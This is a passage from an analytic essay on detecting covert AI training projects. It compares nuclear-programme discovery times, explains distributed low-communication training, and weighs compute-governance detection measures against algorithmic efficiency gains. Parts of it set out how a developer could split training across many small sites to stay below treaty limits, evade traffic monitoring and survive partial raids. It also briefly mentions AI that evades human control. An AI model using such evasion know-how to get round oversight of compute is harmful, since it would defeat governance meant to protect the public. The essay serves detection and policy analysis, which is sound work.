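| Dimona reactor, Israel | 1958 | late 1960 | 2–3 years | Aerial photographs and reports from visitors | None |
| Magnetic enrichment, Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | A defector and inspectors, after Iraq lost a war | About a year |
| Natanz, Iran | 2000 | August 2002 | 2 years | An exiled opposition group | None |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | 2001 | spring 2007 | 6 years | Photographs taken inside the building | None |
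| Fordow, Iran | 2006 | September 2009 | 3 years | Western intelligence | None |
| Yongbyon enrichment hall, North Korea | 2009 | November 2010 | 1½ years | North Korea showed it to American visitors | Days, by its hosts' account |

The median interval is just under three years. Outsiders identified four of the six before they started operating. People provided the decisive evidence more often than satellites did, and the North Korean government chose to reveal its plant.

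The sample is biased, though, because it leaves out sites that nobody has found. Some facilities also stayed out of public view much longer. Independent researchers publicly identified a suspected North Korean enrichment site at Kangson in 2018, about fifteen years after its main hall was built, although American intelligence had reportedly been watching it for years.

As a rough model, suppose that half of all hidden projects are exposed within three years and that the risk is the same every year. The yearly chance of exposure is then 21%, and a tenth of projects stay hidden for ten years. If half stay hidden for six years, the yearly chance is 11%, and nearly a third stay hidden for ten years. The tenth in the first case is close to the planners' 10%, but this is partly a coincidence, because their figure counts only projects that also succeed. The risk probably falls with time, because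 the projects that stay hidden through the early years tend to be the better hidden ones.

On these numbers, the parties to a deal will detect most covert projects if they can wait ten years. But an actor that must strike within a year of a project's start has a 79% to 89% chance of not yet knowing the project exists.

A search before a military strike can miss most of the targets, as it did in Iraq. According to the American air force's own survey of the 1991 Gulf War, planners began the bombing with two nuclear targets on their list, and United Nations inspectors later found more than twenty sites. Iraq had been enriching uranium with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War, and analysts weren't looking for it. The magnets used a great deal of electricity, but the conspicuous power supply didn't help analysts identify the plants because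 they were expecting a different kind.

The Syrian case shows that analysts can find a building without knowing what it is for. American analysts had seen the structure at Al Kibar in satellite images but could not tell what it was until they received photographs taken inside it. They then had high confidence that it was a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President Bush declined to bomb it, and Israel bombed it in September 2007.

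### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear work leaves traces that computing doesn't. In 2003, inspectors in Iran wiped surfaces with cloths and found particles of highly enriched uranium, which showed that the official account was incomplete. A chip that has just trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has been translating text.

Enrichment plants are rare, and a government caught hiding one has few innocent explanations. But China has hundreds of large data centres. A state could hide what a visible data centre is used for, and searchers would then have to find the forbidden work among a great deal of permitted work. The nuclear cases provide little evidence about how well such a search would work.

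Other differences make a large AI project easier to find than a centrifuge plant. A plant that can make enough material for a bomb each year may need only a few megawatts, compared with hundreds for a project of 500,000 chips. A commenter in AI Futures Project's discussion also says that most AI chips probably fail after about five years of use. If that is right, a project would need roughly 100,000 replacements a year to keep 500,000 chips running, and would have to get them from a supply chain that both governments were by then auditing. It could avoid this by running fewer chips as they failed, but it would become slower.

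Most of the nuclear examples also involve smaller and weaker states, which foreign agencies had watched closely for years. China is larger, has better counterintelligence, and can make more of what it needs at home. Even so, in 2021 independent analysts using commercial satellite images found more than 200 missile silos under construction in its western deserts. The silos lay in regular grids and had no civilian use, so they were much easier to interpret than a data centre.

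Late discovery does more harm with AI than with nuclear weapons. A reactor has to run for months before it yields enough plutonium for a weapon, and the material stays in a few places that an enemy can watch or bomb, but a finished AI model is easy to copy. If construction took two years and outsiders find the site six years after work began, the 500,000 chips have already run for four years and performed about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

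## Finding training that is spread over many small sites

If a developer could divide a hidden project's chips among dozens or thousands of small sites, no site would have the substation, rows of cooling units and hundreds of megawatts of power demand that give away a large data centre. Until recently this was impractical, because chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly.

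### Why developers put their chips together

Most large training runs use *data parallelism*. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the data. After every step, the groups average the changes they have computed, so that all the copies stay identical. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which each step takes four seconds of computing. If the averaging takes one more second, the chips spend a fifth of their time waiting. Over the public internet, the averaging might take 60 seconds, and the chips would compute for only 4 seconds in every 64, or about 6% of the time.

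Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters (weights) in this way would take 5,000 years over typical home connections. A single slow or broken chip can also hold up all the others. Even inside data centres, the amount of data that has to move each second grows with the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, this makes three-month runs inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

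### How low-communication training works

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site starts from the same model and trains its own copy for many steps without contacting the others. It then works out the change Δ between the model it started with and the one it has now. The sites average their changes and update the shared model:

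new model = old model − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M,

where *M* is the number of sites, each Δ is the old model minus that site's version, and α sets how far to move. With α at 1, the new model is simply the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo also carries over some of the direction of earlier updates, which its developers found much better than plain averaging. Every site then starts again from the new model.

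In the example from Kryś and colleagues, the chips exchange changes every 500 steps. They work for about 33 minutes and then communicate for one minute, so they are busy 97% of the time. Later versions compress the changes or send them in pieces while training continues.

The copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes training less efficient. Rahman explains this with a landscape in which lower ground means a better model. Two copies may go down neighbouring valleys, and the point halfway between them may be on the hill that separates them.

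### What developers have trained this way

Kryś and colleagues distinguish training runs that one organisation coordinates across its own data centres from "decentralised" runs, in which independent owners contribute hardware. Large companies already do the first, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google did for Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Sites that large would be easy to see from above, but it would be harder to learn that they were training the same model.

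The best-documented large run over the public internet is Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in a report of the same name. The model has 72.7 billion parameters, and its training data came to about 1.1 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run used

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

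Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run. Each round used work from at most 20 contributors, with an average of 16.9. Contributors trained for 20 minutes at a time, then took about 70 seconds to exchange their changes to the model, so their chips were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a much smaller model.

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much data. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6% against Llama's 84.3%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons aren't fully controlled. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned a lot about choosing training data, so spreading out the work may still have hurt performance despite the similar scores.

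Covenant-72B also does not show that sites could stay below the strictest proposed limit. Its organisers expected each contributor to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which is more computing power than the 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unmonitored. The contributors weren't hiding, and they coordinated through a public blockchain. Even so, Lidin and colleagues can say only that at least 70 took part, because registered identities can pass from one participant to another.

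Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo is closer to what a company might do with its own data centres. The sites don't wait for one another, and a coordinating program merges whatever updates have arrived. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, where conventional training needed 198. In real training runs, models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% with conventional training.

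*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear loss of quality in models of up to 9 billion parameters. But the 9-billion-parameter run used only about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, a sixtieth of Covenant-72B's total. The results for more than a million chips come from simulated hardware failures, while the physical experiments used thousands of chips.

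Other developers have made competing claims. During the publicity for Covenant-72B, 0G Labs (2026) claimed in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model with China Mobile eight months earlier. That model would be larger, but training it did not necessarily take more compute, which also depends on the amount of data. According to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an opinion article in favour of the technology, the company Pluralis ran training for an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of mixed GPUs, including gaming cards. Counts of the world's AI chips usually leave out gaming cards.

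All of these runs are far behind the frontier. The table compares Covenant-72B with some conventional runs and the thresholds discussed earlier, using the estimates Rahman cites for the named models.

| Run or threshold | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 |
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7 |
| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ | 21 |
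| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 44 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 138 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 208 |

Epoch AI estimates that the largest models of 2025, such as xAI's Grok 4, took about 1,000 times as much compute as that year's biggest training runs over the internet. Covenant-72B is of the same order of size as those internet runs. A searcher worried only about frontier models can take some comfort from this gap, but one who thinks 10²⁴ FLOP might be dangerous has a much smaller margin, because internet training has already come within a factor of about two of that amount.

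### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI finds that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up around mid-2031. Epoch AI doubts this will happen so soon, more because the networks would struggle to gather enough chips than because of slow connections.

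Epoch AI uses two earlier projects to judge how large a decentralized training network could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. An AI network of that speed could complete about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is close to the compute used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin miners have built equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI hardware might support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On this basis, the largest networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but Epoch AI concludes that they are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

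The forecast is about networks that have to recruit their members, so it is less reassuring about a government or rich company that already owns the chips and has a reason to disperse them. Dispersing them would still make training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight in DiLoCo was equivalent to dividing the compute by 1.5, and a simple extrapolation suggests that a developer using 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same result. Google DeepMind's newer results at eight sites look better than this, and the efficiency loss seems to shrink as models grow, but nobody has published a test of training a large model across thousands of sites.

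Researchers disagree about how much this matters for detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. It cites Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Kryś and colleagues reply, in effect, that low-communication training lets a project spread out its chips but doesn't change how many it needs. Mueller's objection is strong against a plan that relies on spotting buildings, but weaker against one that tracks the chips, which still come from very few factories.

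### What a determined developer might manage

Rahman examines whether a developer could get around a treaty by staying below its registration limit at every site. Rahman estimates that small sites together could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP with about $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with $31 million and 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion.

Between the last two figures, the cost rises about 120-fold for ten times the compute. That compute is also less useful than the same amount in one place, because small sites can't hold very large models and training a small model for too long is wasteful. After correcting for this, Rahman finds that the $3.8 billion network, which costs as much as a large modern data centre, would produce a model about as good as one from 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of well-planned training in one place. That is roughly the compute used to train GPT-4.

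These estimates rely on large extrapolations. Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with no more than 16 sites and 16 billion parameters, then extended them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. Under more pessimistic assumptions about one of the losses, a network of 2,000 sites would achieve only about half as much. Some of the model's other assumptions favor the developer, such as plentiful fresh training data and a willingness to keep a secret run going for two years.

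Rahman warns that the exact figures become very doubtful above 10²⁶ FLOP, while the conclusion that such networks can cross the proposed thresholds is more certain. The estimate for 10²⁴ FLOP is the best supported, since Covenant-72B was trained with nearly half that much compute. It is also the most troubling for anyone trying to find these networks, because many small companies could spend the estimated $1.6 million without attracting attention.

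### Six ways to find or prevent such a network

None of the methods that reveal a large campus works well on small sites. A site with 16 H100s draws about 21 kilowatts, while satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, nearly 500 times as much. Rahman rates six other measures on how well they would work if governments adopted them.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
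|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Registration limit on chip memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |

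These are judgements by one author, who has not tested the measures. None of the six scores better than "medium" against a state. Speed caps score well against private groups, but they would have little effect unless governments drastically slowed ordinary households' connections.

The MIRI draft originally required owners to register clusters based only on their processing speed. Rahman proposes also requiring registration for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Unregistered sites could then hold only smaller models, and a developer would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), a summary published before the paper, claimed that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training frontier-scale models. The paper gives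 an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The extra cost would hardly stop a government, and the memory limit wouldn't locate any sites by itself, but it would give investigators more sites to find.

A chip registry has the best ratings, high against private groups and medium against states. It can show that chips are missing whether they are at one site or many, and a dispersed project needs more chips because it is less efficient. Older chips that can't report their location remain a gap, because Google DeepMind has shown that a single training run can combine different generations of hardware.

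### Why internet traffic gives so little away

Sites that train one model together must communicate, but their network traffic is hard to tell from other traffic. Most internet traffic is encrypted, and an observer without the keys can see only how much data goes where and when. Rahman calculates that a site could contribute to a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP using less than 40 megabits a second. An average American household can send 57 megabits a second and receive 310, so the volume doesn't stand out. The timing isn't much more distinctive. INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged changes to the model only about once every 38 minutes, and an operator has some freedom to choose when.

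False alarms would be a problem even for a very good test. Suppose a country has 100 million internet connections and the test wrongly flags one innocent connection in 10,000. The test would produce 10,000 false alarms, and a network of 100 sites would account for at most 1% of the connections it flagged. Investigators could use such a test to check places they already suspected, but not to search a whole country.

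Detection is more likely to succeed if the developer rents its chips. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) consider customers who divide a large run among several cloud accounts or companies to keep each part below a reporting threshold. (In finance, "structuring" means splitting up a payment to avoid having to report it.) They argue that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, and that these companies already record which hardware each customer uses, for how long, and how much data goes in and out. If the companies also verified their customers' identities and shared reports on large jobs, an investigator could look for parts of the same run.

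Seferis and Fist count this as a success if it forces a developer to take three years or more to train in secret, because the frontier would have moved on by then. They don't claim it would make secret training impossible. Their aim is sensible for a regulator, but not for a searcher who thinks an older frontier model is dangerous enough. The necessary sharing is also mostly missing. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on identifying customers and monitoring their jobs was progressing too slowly. Cloud records also wouldn't cover a developer that owns its chips.

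### More sites, more people and purchases

Every additional site needs premises, power, an internet connection and someone to install and repair the machines. A large project in one building can run with a small, carefully chosen team, but Rahman argues that a dispersed project's risk of exposure grows in proportion to its number of sites. MIRI says that a network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, so its owner could never be sure that no one would report it.

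A larger network is more likely to have a whistleblower. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that each person who knows enough has a 1-in-5,000 chance of talking in a given year. If a network has 2,000 sites with two such people at each, there is about a 55% chance that at least one of them talks within a year and an 80% chance within two. If it has five sites and ten such people in total, the chance is 0.2% in a year. Rahman's estimates imply thousands of sites for 10²⁶ FLOP but only a handful for 10²⁴. Whistleblowers are therefore likely to help most against big networks, which are already the hardest to pay for.

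Even the figure for large networks is probably too high. Someone who looks after one rack of servers may think it belongs to an ordinary hosting business and have nothing to report. When the project belongs to a foreign government, a reward offered from abroad may also fail to tempt or protect an informant in that country, which is why Rahman rates these programmes low against states.

Rahman thinks that a private company in a market economy could not easily hide spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on AI hardware, even if it split the orders, because auditors already know how to look for split payments. There is some reason for caution, since Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators have detected only a quarter of all smuggling. An order for $1.6 million of hardware would be tiny compared with the largest alleged smuggling cases.

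### From one site to the rest

Spreading training over many sites makes a project easier to notice but harder to find completely. Suppose a project has 100 sites, and a searcher has a 2% chance of discovering each one in a year, independently of the others. The searcher then has an 87% chance of discovering at least one site that year, but practically no chance of discovering all 100 separately. Finding the whole project therefore depends on whether the first site leads to the others.

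In some designs, finding one site could lead to the others. Covenant-72B's contributors uploaded their changes to online storage whose location every other contributor could see, so anyone who examined one machine could have found the storage the rest were using. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a site normally exchanges data only with the coordinating program. Its records would lead an investigator to the coordinator, perhaps in another country, and the investigator would need access to it to identify the remaining sites. Bank records and staff might be a quicker route, since someone must be paying for the sites.

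The owner may also deny that the site is part of anything larger. Sixteen chips are legal under the MIRI draft, and many businesses would have a use for them. An inspector who can measure the electricity supply might at least establish whether the chips are training a model. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method for detecting the regular rhythm that training steps produce in a facility's power use. In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide the training, the method caught at least 96% of training runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the inference work it was meant to distinguish from training. Only one of eight evasion strategies defeated it over short periods, and after a full day of observation it still caught at least 87% of the runs that used that strategy.

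Those results are for a monitored computing cluster. The method might carry over to a small site in a dispersed network, because the chips there still train in steps between exchanges, but somebody would have to find the site and install a meter first. A positive result would show that the site was training something, but not which model it was or where else it was being trained.

Rahman recommends that inspectors visit suspected sites at the same time, because a network like Decoupled DiLoCo keeps training when some of its sites disappear. In Google DeepMind's simulation of 1.2 million chips that often failed, a run divided into eight parts spent 88% of its capacity on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional run that could shrink and regrow around failures. The engineers wanted to protect training against broken hardware, but their design would also help a project survive a raid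 on only some of its sites.

If a raid found 95 of 100 equal sites, the remaining five would have a twentieth of the computing power and would need 20 years to do what all 100 could do in one. That would be close to success for an agreement with continuing inspections, but it could be a failure for an actor that gets only one chance. In the basic form of DiLoCo, every site holds a complete copy of the model, so each of the five would have everything the project had trained up to the last exchange. Kryś and colleagues describe a harder case, a network with no central coordinator that could reorganise itself and admit new members after losing old ones. Nobody had fully built one when they wrote in 2025, though some start-ups aimed to.

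## How better algorithms and published models shrink the target

A site that is too small to train a dangerous model this year may be large enough next year, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If *C*₀ is the compute that a capability requires today, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the required compute after *t* years is

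*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ ÷ *g*ᵗ.

At *g* = 3, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP shrinks to 3.3 × 10²⁶ after one year and to 1.1 × 10²⁶ after two. A searcher can also turn the formula round. If the search reliably finds any site that can do more than *F* FLOP, the time until the dangerous run fits into a smaller site is

*t* = ln(*C*₀ ÷ *F*) ÷ ln *g*.

A 10-megawatt site, about the smallest that satellite images reliably show, can do about 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 180 days if it is full of H100s. A training run that now needs 10²⁷ FLOP would fit there once better algorithms had cut its compute 21-fold. That would take nearly three years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year (*g* = 3), and about nine months if it falls by a factor of 60. Serious researchers have published both values of *g*.

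### How researchers measure the gain

The figure of three comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and started from a known relation between a model's size and its errors:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*ᵅ + *B* ÷ *D*ᵝ,

where *L* measures how badly the model predicts text, *N* is its number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and the rest are constants. To represent progress, they let each parameter and each piece of data count for more every year, and looked for the growth rates that best fitted the models' results. They found that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to three.

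The estimate covers only *pre-training*, the main run in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It leaves out *post-training*, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Post-training has become much more important since 2023. The method also incorrectly treats all developers as equally good at any given date.

A year later a partly overlapping team replaced text prediction with a broader measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score for each model. They then assumed that

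capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* is what a model gains from more compute with the same methods, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in a family share a recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore

*e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

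The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone would give 4, using Llama 3.1 alone would give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. When the team followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures something slightly different, the rate at which the training compute needed to reach a given score falls after a model first reaches it. The analysis takes models from 2023 to 2025, finds the record for least training compute at each level of an index of ten tests, and fits a line through the records. The median reduction across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold.

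The compute needed to reach a given capability level falls twofold a year at one level and 30,000-fold at another. This is partly because Grok 3 reached the second level with an enormous amount of compute and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with much less. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both thought to be inefficient, were responsible for the result. Without them, the average fell to 44-fold a year and the median stayed at 16-fold. The author and the commenter then made similar predictions, 20-fold and 13-fold, for how far the compute needed to match one efficient Chinese model would fall in the following year.

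One pair of models makes the fast rates easier to believe. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model did better on tests and took roughly a tenth of the compute to train, which is equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold a year. But it "thinks" before it answers and uses many more words to do so, so running it takes more compute, which offsets some of the saving in training. Newer models may also do well partly because their developers trained them with the tests in mind. The MIRI author estimates an overall rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

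Other recent estimates are mostly lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about four from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of running open-weight models to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This is the cost of using models, not training them, but it is some evidence against the fastest rates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by one of the researchers behind the figures of three and six, puts the gain at about ten once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

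### Repeating a result is easier than getting it first

Much of the gain may come from better data. Epoch AI points out that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs don't look that different. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers mostly improved their training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports small-scale tests comparing the effect of design changes since GPT-2 with that of improvements in public training data since 2019. On what the paper calls a naive reading, better data explains most of the progress up to 2024.

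Some of that data comes from other models. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Measured rates of catch-up include such savings, because analysts usually count only the compute used to train the smaller model.

Distillation lets a small project copy a capability that some model already has, but does little to help anyone reach a capability that no model has yet. For a searcher, the frontier estimates of roughly three to ten are therefore the better guide until somebody builds the dangerous system, and the catch-up rate applies after that. The actor in Yudkowsky's argument is in the second situation, since it already has a powerful AI and wants to stop everyone else from getting one. Its rivals would know that such a system can be built, might have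 heard roughly how, and might have its outputs to train on.

### How soon a run drops out of sight

The table applies the formula to a run that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. The third column adds better chips. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.3-fold a year in computing power per dollar. A searcher looking for power and heat needs the figure per watt, which is assumed here to grow at the same rate. The last column gives the time until sixteen H100s, the most hardware that the MIRI draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could do the run in 180 days.

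| Yearly gain | Years until a 10 MW site is enough | The same, with better chips | Years until sixteen H100s are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8.4 |
| 6× | 1.7 | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| 10× | 1.3 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 16× | 1.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 60× | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

Better chips make little difference compared with better algorithms, except at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress. The starting estimate of the compute needed also matters less than one might expect. If the dangerous run takes 10²⁸ FLOP, ten times that estimate, a tenfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency cancels the difference in a year.

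*The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of estimates from 3 to 60 and warns that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough. A list of every site above a given size is therefore useful to a searcher only for a limited time. At a tenfold gain, a perfect list of sites above 10 megawatts would cover a run of 10²⁷ FLOP for about sixteen months.

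### More people can pay for a smaller run

The cost falls along with the size. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price.

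The number of new actors this adds depends on how many have medium-sized budgets, which nobody has counted. Suppose ten organisations could pay for 10²⁷ FLOP today, and each year algorithms improve sixfold and chips get 1.3 times cheaper. In one version of the table, the number of organisations grows by the same factor as the cost falls, and in the more cautious version it grows by the square root of that factor.

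| Years from now | Hardware cost | Able to pay, in proportion | Able to pay, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.2 billion | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | $1.1 billion | 78 | 28 |
| 2 | $135 million | 610 | 78 |
| 3 | $17 million | 4,700 | 220 |

Hardware prices may be falling faster than that, since *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the long-run improvement in compute per dollar at 1.5-fold a year. Most of these organisations would never try to build a dangerous AI, but if 78 did, and a searcher had an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all would be under 2%.

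### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula treats *g* as the same for every size of run. The best evidence against this is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team at MIT tried to account for this gain by training small models with and without the main inventions of the period. Together, the changes they tested produced less than a tenfold gain. Even with generous allowances for inventions from other papers, the total was under a hundredfold.

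They then trained models of several sizes and found that switching from LSTMs to the *Transformer* became more valuable with scale. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, and the Transformer is the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a low standard of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. They extrapolated a 352-fold gain at the scale of typical leading models in 2023. On a logarithmic scale, the switch and a better balance between model size and data together accounted for 88% of the gain that the team could explain.

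If this holds generally, small projects benefit much less than the formula implies. Gundlach and colleagues say that progress for small developers may have been slower than the improvement in hardware. They also warn that the measured rate depends on the baseline. A series of growing models can appear to improve 63% a year compared with an LSTM, and not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. A hidden project with few chips would then reach a limit that better algorithms could not raise.

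This result is tentative. The team's largest models had about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the result extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) examined whether the amount models gain from extra compute has changed over time. Its estimates were all in the direction Gundlach's theory predicts, but none was statistically significant.

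Scale-dependence may well protect against dangerous AI on a laptop, but much less against a run on a few hundred chips. Gundlach and colleagues find only a 20-fold gain for small runs of around 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 performs in about 25 seconds. Their 2023 estimate, for runs of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, is a total gain of 3,360-fold. A dangerous project that shrinks from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP would still be larger than those runs.

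### Chips for experiments and for running copies

Researchers need computers to test ideas, but a project with little hardware might still develop useful algorithms. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Yet a team limited to eight H100s could have developed half of the 36, as could a team limited to the total number of operations used to train GPT-2.

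Counting innovations may understate the obstacle, because a few of them produced most of the gain. Some ideas also work only in big models, and teams without big models can't tell which. Training a model to reason at length, for example, would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

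On the other hand, the Transformer, the most valuable invention on Gundlach's list, took little compute to find. The Google team that introduced it in 2017 trained its largest version for three and a half days on eight GPUs. Others needed years and far more hardware to learn how well the design scaled, but a hidden project today would start with that knowledge. It would have to make its own discoveries only if the rest of the world stopped publishing.

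After training, a project needs chips to run its model. As a rough calculation, suppose that a small, 10-megawatt site with 7,700 H100s has used 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model on the usual 20 or so tokens of text per parameter. The model would have about 630 billion parameters and need about 1.3 × 10¹² operations for each token it writes. If the chips reach 10% of their full speed when running the model, the site can produce about 600,000 tokens a second, enough for 12,000 copies each writing 50 tokens a second.

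OpenAI, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could have run more than 200 times as many copies. That difference would matter in a contest between rival AIs, but not if a few thousand copies of a system that nobody can control are enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The leader improves too

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of rising efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, so the richest developer moves ahead too. In their model, a large investor reaches a capability first, followed by a medium-sized company and eventually an individual, but by then the large investor has something better.

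They conclude that dangerous capabilities will usually appear first in the projects that spend the most, which gives governments some time. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level after ln 100 ÷ ln *g* years, which is 4.2 years at a threefold annual gain, 2.0 at tenfold and 1.1 at sixtyfold. Yudkowsky's "six months or three years" is therefore a reasonable range for followers whose compute isn't too far below the leader's. If the leader raises its spending, it reaches the next capability sooner and widens its lead, but this doesn't delay the follower in reaching the leader's present level.

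A lead is useful if the stronger AI can defend against the weaker. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that a leading developer's model could find and fix security holes before a less capable one exploits them. They are less hopeful about biology, where an attacker may need much less skill than a defender, and about AI that evades human control. They also note that the leader loses its advantage where performance has a ceiling.

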